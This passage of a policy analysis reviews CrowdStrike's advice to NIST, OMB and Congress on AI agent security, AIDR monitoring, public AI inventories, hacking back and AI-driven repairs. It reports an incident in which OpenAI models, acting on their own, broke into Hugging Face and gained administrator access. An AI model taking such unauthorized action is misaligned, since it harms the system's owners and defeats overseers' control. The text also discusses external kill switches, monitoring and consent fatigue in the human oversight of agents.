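A better argument for asking people less often is that employees who receive too many requests may approve them automatically, which defeats the purpose of asking. Two NIST staff members warn of this "consent fatigue" in NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post that draws on comments about the identity paper. They discuss approving a plan of action in advance as one way to reduce the number of requests. Other companies that commented on agent security, including Okta and ServiceNow, wanted more human oversight where an agent has more freedom or the stakes are higher, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam.

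CrowdStrike's chief executive, Kurtz, has since promoted the usual kind of human control. In November 2026, he introduced an "AI Kill Switch" that lets people stop any agent. *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) quotes him as writing that it "lives outside the model, at runtime, where an agent can't argue with it". His argument is also a good reason not to rely on training, which works inside the model.

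### AIDR as advice and as a product

In its March comment, CrowdStrike repeated its warning against fixed technical requirements. It also wrote that organizations without an AIDR tool "could lack crucial visibility" into their agents.

The two statements are compatible if AIDR is only a label for a set of tasks. Besides monitoring and limits, CrowdStrike includes in AIDR protecting agents' identities and access, preventing data leaks, and protecting AI applications in the cloud. A voluntary recommendation to do these things would leave organizations free to choose how to do them.

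The security case for these measures is strong. Passwords and permissions don't reveal when an agent misuses its legitimate access, and nobody can protect an agent they don't know about. Government agencies have reached similar conclusions. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) includes monitoring for unexpected activity and shutting it down. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents.

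NIST could do all of this without using the term AIDR. It could ask organizations to find unapproved AI, record what agents do and be able to cut off their access. They might do that with one AIDR product, several other tools or their own software. Leaving out the term would also suit the profile better, because Megas and colleagues promised "technology-neutral recommendations".

The wording matters even though the profile is voluntary. In *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects that the profile could become a benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and people suing over poor security. Wallsten and Oh Lam make the same point about NIST standards in general and add that insurers may adopt them. A company that lacked a product called AIDR might then have to explain why, even if its other tools did the same work.

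On November 2, 2026, CrowdStrike announced agreements to buy Fiddler AI, which traces the decisions of AI agents and flags changes in their behavior, and Dreadnode, which tests AI systems for weaknesses before release. According to Otto, the *Wall Street Journal* put the prices at $400 million for Fiddler AI and $95 million for Dreadnode. CrowdStrike expected to complete both deals in the last quarter of its 2027 fiscal year.

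Fiddler's technology fits the monitoring that CrowdStrike recommended to NIST. Dreadnode's fits less closely, since CrowdStrike's March 9 comment did not recommend attacking agents to test them before deployment. The purchases increase what CrowdStrike stands to gain if NIST follows its advice, but they came months after the advice, so they don't show that CrowdStrike gave it in order to sell these particular products.

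### How other commenters answered

Much of CrowdStrike's advice on agents was common among the comments NIST received. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that the most frequent request, made by companies including Amazon and Microsoft, was to extend existing NIST guidance instead of starting again. CrowdStrike also asked for consistency with existing guidance. Many commenters also wanted agents to have their own identities, with narrow permissions that an organization can revoke quickly.

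CrowdStrike's March 9 comment does not discuss isolation, which means running an agent in a closed-off environment where it can do less damage. Several companies, including CrowdStrike's competitor Palo Alto Networks, wanted to combine isolation with narrow permissions and monitoring.

That comment also dealt mainly with attackers, although NIST had asked about models that cause harm without any attack. Anthropic and Microsoft argued that federal guidance on security incidents doesn't fit an agent that causes harm with legitimate access. CrowdStrike came closer to addressing this problem in April, when it expanded its definition of unusual behavior to include behavior that "strays from the intent of the human involved".

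Wallsten and Oh Lam also count CrowdStrike among the commenters who wanted at least one enforcement layer that sits outside the model and follows fixed rules. They list two CrowdStrike filings, and the one dated March 9 does not contain this argument.

CrowdStrike recommended what it sells, and several other companies likewise promoted their own approaches to agent identity. Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that the design NIST chooses could give its owner a lasting advantage. They doubt that any one company can dominate the process, because the commenters sell many different parts of the technology. ACT, a trade group for app developers, worried that NIST might write guidance only large companies can afford to follow. CrowdStrike's long list of monitoring and threat-hunting measures raises the same concern.

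### What NIST has published since

NIST has not yet decided on CrowdStrike's requests for the Cyber AI Profile. NIST had planned to release a fuller draft in 2026, and it held three working sessions in April and May. In mid-November, the project page still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments", according to NCCoE's *Cyber SI Profile*. (NCCoE is the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, the part of NIST that runs the project, and SI stands for "Super Intelligence", now the federal government's term for AI.)

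Work on agent identity has progressed further. In their August post, the NIST staff members recommended giving agents their own identities, narrow permissions and short-lived credentials, and using standards such as OAuth. They also discussed how to pass a person's authorization along a chain of agents, one of the cases CrowdStrike had raised. They recommended isolating some agents and did not mention AIDR.

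NIST followed this in October with a post on design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). It has also released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback continuously, according to NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It has not issued final guidance.

On November 9, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on AI agents and ways to reduce the harm. It intends the document to inform later standards and practice guides, and is accepting comments until December 18.

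## How does CrowdStrike want government to use AI and defend against AI-enabled attacks?

CrowdStrike wants government agencies to defend their networks with AI and monitor the AI their staff already use. The case for doing this quickly depends on how much AI helps attackers, and the company's view of how much it helps them has changed since 2023.

### How CrowdStrike describes the threat

When Sheldon testified to a House Judiciary subcommittee in October 2023, he spoke mostly about what attackers might do. He said they had "expressed interest" in using AI to write more convincing phishing messages, find software flaws and make deepfakes (House Judiciary Committee, transcript of *IP and Strategic Competition with China*, 2023). In February 2024, CrowdStrike told NIST that AI could help unsophisticated attackers but did not yet appear to be "elevating threats from actors that are already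 sophisticated".

Meyers, who leads the company's work on hacking groups, was similarly measured that September. He told a House Homeland Security subcommittee that attackers mainly used AI for disinformation, faster research and writing scripts. A member asked whether AI would go on to write malicious code. Meyers had researched this and thought "right now it's not there", because the user still had to know how to compile and debug the code. He added that the technology was improving every day, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *An Outage Strikes* (2025).

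By January 2026, Bagley was calling AI "a new accelerant" that helped attackers automate their methods. He didn't think it had changed their motives, but it had given them new targets in other people's AI systems. A month later, CrowdStrike contradicted what it had told NIST about sophisticated attackers. In its 2026 Global Threat Report, an annual review of hacking activity, it wrote that AI had "amplified the most advanced ones" too, a line quoted in ASIS International's *Attackers Increasingly Use AI To Target Trust, CrowdStrike Finds*.

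The two statements are compatible, since AI improved a great deal in two years. In the press release for the report, CrowdStrike (2026) wrote that FANCY BEAR, a Russia-linked group, had used malware containing a language model to explore victims' systems and collect documents. The example shows that an advanced group has adopted AI, but not how much the group gained from it. "Accelerant" is a fair word, because the company's researchers found that attackers used AI to improve existing methods and not to create new kinds of attack, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly in the Last Year, Warns CrowdStrike*.

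Kurtz made a much stronger claim at a company conference in September 2026: "Every [attacker is] now operating with nation-state capabilities" (Alspach, 2026, *George Kurtz’s 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026*). His main example was a recent incident in which OpenAI models, acting on their own, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and gained administrator access to several internal systems. The incident is good evidence of what the most capable models can do, but it doesn't show that every criminal has such a model or can use it well. Kurtz made the claim while launching SafeMind, a set of AI models for defenders, which he said would give them the same capabilities as attackers.

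### What the 89% figure counts

The company's best-known statistic on AI attacks is an 89% rise in 2025, which Sheldon cited in June 2026 to support urgent federal action. CrowdStrike has described what rose in several ways. Its press release uses "AI-enabled attacks" in the headline, but the text says "AI-enabled adversaries" increased their "operations" and, later, their "activity". On the report's web page, CrowdStrike (2026) describes an "increase in attacks by AI-enabled adversaries".

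Attacks by groups that use AI can increase without any increase in attacks that involve AI. Suppose a hacking group carried out 100 attacks in 2024 and 189 in 2025, and used AI in ten of them each year. Attacks by this AI-enabled adversary rose by 89%, but the number in which it used AI didn't change. Most of CrowdStrike's wordings, including Sheldon's, fit a count of everything AI-using groups did. ASIS International took the 89% figure to mean attacks in which the attackers used AI, and the press release's headline encourages that reading.

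The press release doesn't define an AI-enabled adversary or give the number of attacks behind the percentage. It is also unclear whether CrowdStrike compared the same groups in both years. If it added groups to the category as they took up AI, the total could rise even if no group became more active. The figure is therefore reasonable evidence that groups known to use AI were busier, but officials can't use it to determine how many attacks AI caused or made worse.

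CrowdStrike also linked AI to faster intrusions. For criminal groups, the average breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to others, fell from 62 minutes to 48, according to figures Kurtz gave at the conference, and then to 29 minutes in 2025. AI may have sped up the decline, but CrowdStrike's press release does not compare intrusions with and without AI. The figure is still useful to security teams because they have less time to respond, whatever the cause.

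### Rules for agencies' own use of AI

In December 2023, CrowdStrike commented on OMB's draft memorandum on how federal agencies should govern their use of AI. Its comments, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), support most of the draft. The draft would require each agency to appoint a chief AI officer and set up a governance body. CrowdStrike called this logical and asked that agencies be free to adjust the roles as they learned what worked.

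OMB also planned minimum safeguards for AI that affects people's safety or rights. CrowdStrike liked this approach because it didn't apply to other uses, and warned OMB not to define the terms so broadly that they covered "any AI application". The safeguards would then have applied to security software, which is rarely used to make decisions about members of the public.

On procurement, CrowdStrike wanted OMB to keep an instruction to agencies to promote competition and watch for vendors that unfairly favor their own products. This is sound policy that also suits the company, which competes with Microsoft and others that sell security together with other software. In 2026, Bagley told Congress that security technology included in "an add-on bundle" was unlikely to work as well. He offered no evidence for this, and CrowdStrike sells its own products together on one platform. In its OMB comment,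 the company also recommended that agencies use generative AI trained on validated sources, "like Charlotte", its own product.

### The dispute over public inventories

CrowdStrike's main disagreement with OMB was about disclosure. The draft memorandum would have agencies publish a list of their AI uses, a compliance plan and an AI strategy. CrowdStrike accepted that reviewing AI uses could help an agency, but "caution[ed] against publicly disclosing" the results because attackers could target the listed applications or wait for someone to find a flaw in one of them.

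This is a real risk when a list names products and versions, because an attacker who learns of a new flaw would know which agencies to target. The risk is much smaller if an agency publishes only what it uses AI for, such as sorting benefit claims.

A public inventory of an agency's AI systems could matter a lot to someone whose claim a system wrongly flags as fraud, because people can't challenge the use of a system they don't know about. Members of Congress and researchers also need the inventories to check whether agencies apply the required safeguards. If an agency kept its inventory private, only the agency could judge which of its systems were risky.

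CrowdStrike objected to publishing any of the three documents, even though a strategy or compliance plan needn't name any product. OMB had asked what kind of information agencies should make public, so the company could have proposed withholding only product names, versions and details of security tools. CrowdStrike had also made a disclosure of this type itself nine months earlier, when Bagley told Congress that CISA used the company's technology to defend its own networks.

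The company was also objecting to something the law already required. President Trump had ordered agencies to publish inventories in 2020, in Executive Order 13960, and Congress wrote the requirement into law in December 2022. Both the order and the law allowed agencies to protect sensitive information.

OMB's final memorandum, M-24-10, kept all three publication requirements in March 2024. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 with M-25-21, which also requires agencies to publish inventories and compliance plans, and larger agencies to publish strategies. Neither memorandum requires the Defense Department or intelligence agencies to publish inventories. CrowdStrike fared better on the definitions. M-25-21 applies the safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Most security software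 probably falls outside that definition.

### Advice to Congress

In his 2023 testimony, Sheldon asked Congress to support AI innovation in fields like cybersecurity, invest in intelligence about attackers, and strengthen federal networks, which he expected attackers using AI to target early. He argued for supporting innovation because attackers would keep using AI "regardless of the rules of the road for defenders". That is true, but he did not name a rule that would slow defenders down.

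Sheldon was more specific about small businesses, suggesting tax incentives to help them buy managed security services, in which an outside company watches their systems around the clock. CrowdStrike sells such services, but few small companies can staff a security team day and night. The subcommittee's chair also asked whether Congress should require security tests like the stress tests for banks, but Sheldon didn't say. He praised CISA's "secure by design" campaign, which aims to make technology companies responsible for delivering safe products so that vulnerable users don't have to protect themselves alone.

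In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million devices, according to the House Homeland Security Committee record, and disrupted flights, surgeries and emergency call centers. At the hearing that followed, the chair of the full committee asked Meyers whether AI had decided to release the update, and Meyers said it had not.

CrowdStrike regularly sends its software new instructions for recognizing threats. *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (Meyers, 2024) explains that the problem arose when one set contained an extra input for which the software had no matching rule, and the company's checks missed the mismatch. CrowdStrike sent that set to all customers at once. It now releases new instructions in stages and lets customers delay them.

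The outage is relevant to CrowdStrike's later proposals for federal networks, though it is not evidence about the dangers of AI. Security software needs deep access to a computer so that intruders can't disable the software, and a vendor's mistake can therefore do as much damage as an attack. The outage affected several federal bodies, including the Social Security Administration and CISA.

At that hearing, Meyers also said he expected many organizations to run their own AI systems and warned that attackers could "poison the data" used to train them. Bagley made a similar argument in January 2026, but he also recommended a product category, AIDR.

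### The case against "hacking back"

At the same January hearing, members considered whether victims of cyberattacks, or companies working for them, should be allowed to break into the attackers' systems. Bagley opposed this but acknowledged why the idea had once appealed to people. About 15 years earlier, hackers sometimes left stolen files on a poorly protected server before collecting them. A victim who found the server might have been able to delete the only stolen copy, but had no legal way to do it.

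Attackers now tend to work through other people's accounts and shared cloud services, so a victim who strikes back may hit another victim. Bagley also warned that private attacks could disrupt police investigations, or provoke retaliation that grows into a conflict between states. He wanted to leave offense to professionals with legal authority, oversight and a way to avoid interfering with one another's operations.

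Bagley told the subcommittee that "the status quo isn't working" and that attackers faced few consequences. He wanted the government to disrupt hacking groups far more often. Under his proposal, CISA would consult companies, draw up a "Most Wanted"-style list of ransomware groups, and coordinate police action with efforts to stop the groups from cashing out. He thought the legal powers already existed but officials lacked the will to use them routinely. In 2017, CrowdStrike had called for taking down one botnet (a network of hijacked computers) a week, and Bagley conceded that nobody had come close to that pace.

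This record makes his alternative look optimistic, but it doesn't weaken his objection to a free-for-all. His argument is weaker against a narrower scheme in which the government licenses a few companies and approves each operation, because that would supply much of the oversight he found missing. His position is hard to explain as a sales pitch, since victims might hire companies like CrowdStrike to hack back.

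### The June 2026 proposals

After President Trump signed order 14409, CrowdStrike published five proposals for carrying it out. One involves an agentic security operations center (agentic SOC), a security team's monitoring center where AI agents do much of the sorting, investigation and response.

| Proposal | Problem it addresses | Related CrowdStrike business |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy AIDR across federal agencies | Staff are using more AI, some of it without approval | Sells AIDR |
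| Strengthen identity protection | Attackers use stolen logins, and AI agents add many more accounts to protect | Sells identity protection |
| Use an agentic SOC | Analysts working by hand are too slow | Sells security agents |
| Set up a CISA-run repair program | Small utilities can't fix the flaws that AI finds | Names two of its services as ready |
| Scan open-source code at the repository | Many users pay to scan the same code | Names none |

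CrowdStrike wanted the AIDR deployment to be modeled on the 2021 order on EDR. It argued that this "single step" could dramatically improve the security of federal systems. Agencies need to know which AI tools their staff use and what those tools can reach. But AIDR is a much newer kind of product than EDR was in 2021, and CrowdStrike had called it "emerging" in January 2026. That same month, Bagley described AIDR to Congress but left it off his list of the best security investments for companies, which included EDR, threat hunting and cloud security. The spread of AI agents since then may justify the change, but the company didn't explain it.

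A federal AIDR requirement is also in tension with CrowdStrike's dislike of prescriptive requirements, because it would specify the kind of tool to use. As with the EDR order, CrowdStrike could reply that a government may set stricter rules for its own networks. The government pays for the systems, holds citizens' data, and can't let one careless agency expose the others. Such a rule also puts no burden on private companies.

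That answers the complaint that regulation stifles business, but not CrowdStrike's objections that fixed rules go out of date and encourage box-ticking, which apply equally to a federal department. Bagley made a similar point in January, telling Congress that agencies can spend money on security without buying the best technology or operating it correctly. In December 2023, CrowdStrike asked OMB for "principles rather than prescriptive requirements" even for the government's own use of AI.

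OMB or CISA could avoid much of the problem by asking for results and letting each agency choose its tools, as NIST does. If officials did require AIDR by name, the 2024 outage suggests they should also insist on staged updates and avoid relying on one vendor. The passage CrowdStrike cited from order 14409 calls for faster defense of civilian networks but doesn't name any type of tool.

The company said less about identity and the agentic SOC. It urged agencies to fix "longstanding weaknesses" in how they manage identities but didn't say which to fix first. NIST staff have since given more detailed advice on AI agents' identities, but agencies don't have to follow it. On the agentic SOC, Bagley had told Congress that AI agents could analyze malware, do some threat hunting and decide which flaws to fix first. That could help an overworked team. Neither he nor Sheldon gave error rates, which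 agencies would need before letting AI agents act alone.

### Repairs for small utilities

CrowdStrike's most original proposal is a "Sensitive Remediations Program", in which CISA would work with private companies to repair systems for organizations that can't do it themselves. For example, researchers may use AI to find a flaw in a rural water utility's software, but the utility may have nobody to fix it.

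The outage showed how serious this problem can be. The first fix required someone to work on each affected computer by hand. At the 2024 hearing, a member from Mississippi said that rural communities might have waited days for a technician. He asked what help CrowdStrike had given them, and Meyers promised to answer later.

In the article, CrowdStrike proposed that the government create a program and, in the same paragraph, offered itself as a supplier. It described its Frontier AI Readiness and Resilience Service and Project QuiltWorks as "readily available for this purpose", though it added that the program could use several partners. *AWS CrowdStrike partnership takes on agentic AI threats* (Nicole, 2026) describes Project QuiltWorks as also part of the company's commercial work with Amazon's cloud business.

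The idea could still be worthwhile, since small utilities can't pay much and a public program may be the only way to get the work done. But CrowdStrike didn't say what the program would cost, how CISA would choose the companies, or who would be liable if a repair shut down a water pump. CISA would need open competition and published prices to keep the program from becoming a subsidy for the vendor that suggested it.

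On October 8, 2026, the AI developer Anthropic announced a private effort with a similar aim. It would work with 11 companies, including CrowdStrike and its competitor Palo Alto Networks, to find and fix flaws in critical infrastructure. Anthropic contributes its Claude models, engineers and threat research, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*. Anthropic described the work with these providers as a first step toward learning which methods are practical, and acknowledged that infrastructure is hard to defend "in many ways that AI cannot fix".

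The program could test whether CrowdStrike's idea works, but it is run by Anthropic, whereas CrowdStrike proposed one run by CISA. A private company can choose whom to help and stop when it likes, while a public program could give priority to the utilities whose failure would do the most harm.

### Scanning open-source code

Open-source software is code that anyone may use and inspect, and much of it is stored in a few large online repositories. CrowdStrike proposed that the government encourage the owners of these repositories to scan widely used projects for flaws and notify the people who maintain them. Thousands of users then wouldn't each have to pay to search the same code with AI.

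The saving is real, but someone still has to repair the flaws. Volunteers maintain many open-source projects, and a scanner that sends them hundreds of reports may add to the flood of AI-discovered flaws that CrowdStrike warned about. A store of unrepaired flaws would also be valuable to an attacker who broke into it.

CrowdStrike suggested that code scanning could be voluntary, with a badge for projects that take part. It also hoped that users would eventually abandon projects that don't, which would make participation less voluntary in practice. The badge could also mislead people, because a project could display it without fixing the problems a scan found.

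Anthropic now offers a version of the voluntary scan. Johnson reports that projects can sign up for free periodic scans and receive an explanation of each flaw, a demonstration of how to exploit it and suggested repairs. Anthropic started the service after some maintainers asked for everything its models had found, including results no person had reviewed. Maintainers who use it get reports sooner but have to identify the errors themselves.
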